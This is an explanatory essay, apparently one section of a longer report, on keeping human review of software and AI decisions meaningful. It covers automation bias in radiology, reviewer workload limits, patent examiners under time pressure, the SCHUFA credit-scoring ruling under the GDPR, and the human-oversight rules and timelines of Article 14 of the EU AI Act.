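Deming's advice didn't end final inspection. Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14* that car makers still test every engine. Checks before the software runs can catch only problems somebody anticipated, but a person looking at the finished result may notice one nobody expected.

Final reviewers can also prevent a great deal of harm from false alarms. The arbitrators in the London screening study removed most of the software's false alarms, and they could often draw on earlier mammograms that the software hadn't used. A loan officer may similarly know that an applicant missed payments while in hospital, even if the credit score doesn't reflect this.

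How well this works depends on the reviewer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings, but an organisation that gives final checks to its most junior staff should take this result seriously.

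Finally, someone needs the authority to refuse a decision. Automated checks can flag a doubtful one, but a person can stop it, explain why, and answer for the outcome. That authority is worth having even if the reviewer rarely uses it, as long as they have enough time to work out when to refuse.

### When review becomes a formality

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the need for time as an inequality:

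V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes to review properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. A reviewer with eight hours can spend eight minutes on each of 60 drafts. If 240 drafts arrive, the reviewer can spend only two minutes on each, or read a quarter of them properly and approve the rest unread, and the log will show 240 human approvals in both cases.

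A manager who counts only the errors caught may not notice the problem either. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors. In 1,000 drafts, the reviewer catches 40 errors and misses 10. If the number of drafts doubles and the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors, the reviewer still catches 40 but misses 60.

Patent offices provide some evidence that time pressure has this effect. Naito cites research on examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

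Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. If the workload grows by 30% a year, it will outgrow a one-time doubling of review capacity in 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, using features that are easy to count, such as the number of claims in a patent application. Nobody has tested this proposal in practice. The argument also applies mainly where anyone can submit material, as with patents, court filings and academic papers. A hospital's caseload doesn't grow just because AI makes writing easier.

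Naito also argues that having a second AI system check the first doesn't solve the problem. The second system can make mistakes too, so a person who approves its verdicts without looking further hasn't really reviewed anything. That is a fair description of each approval, but an organisation can use random audits to measure how many errors the second system misses, without repeating all of its work.

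A filter can help an overloaded reviewer by passing on fewer cases, which leaves enough time to examine each one properly. But no person examines the cases it holds back, which matters for laws that rely on human involvement.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023).

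SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

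The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how the score worked, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't have that information. Automated decisions of this kind are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to contest the decision and have a human intervene.

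The court didn't say exactly how much influence a score needs to have. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling rests on a German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It is less clear what would happen if banks overruled low scores a third of the time. But an organisation whose reviewers nearly always follow the software shouldn't assume that its decisions count as human because the reviewers sign them.

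The GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If a recruiter reads only the shortlisted applications, the software's rejections are therefore presumably still automated decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

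These obligations don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

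#### Does anyone have to check the cleared cases?

Neither the SCHUFA ruling nor Article 14 expressly requires anyone to examine the cases a system has cleared. The GDPR right to human intervention depends on the affected person using it, and a woman whose mammogram the software has wrongly cleared has no reason to use it. The CJEU added, however, that national laws authorising automated decisions must require measures to minimise the risk of errors. A lawyer could argue that this includes auditing cleared cases, but the ruling doesn't mention them being audited.

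The strictest human check in Article 14 applies only to cases the software flags. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The two-person check protects people from false matches, but no one has to check whether the software missed somebody it should have recognised.

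Another part of Article 14 gives a stronger basis for checking cleared cases. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They could hardly detect a sudden rise in missed targets without seeing some cleared cases, so one could read this as requiring access to them. But the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and it doesn't specify how many cleared cases to check, or how often.
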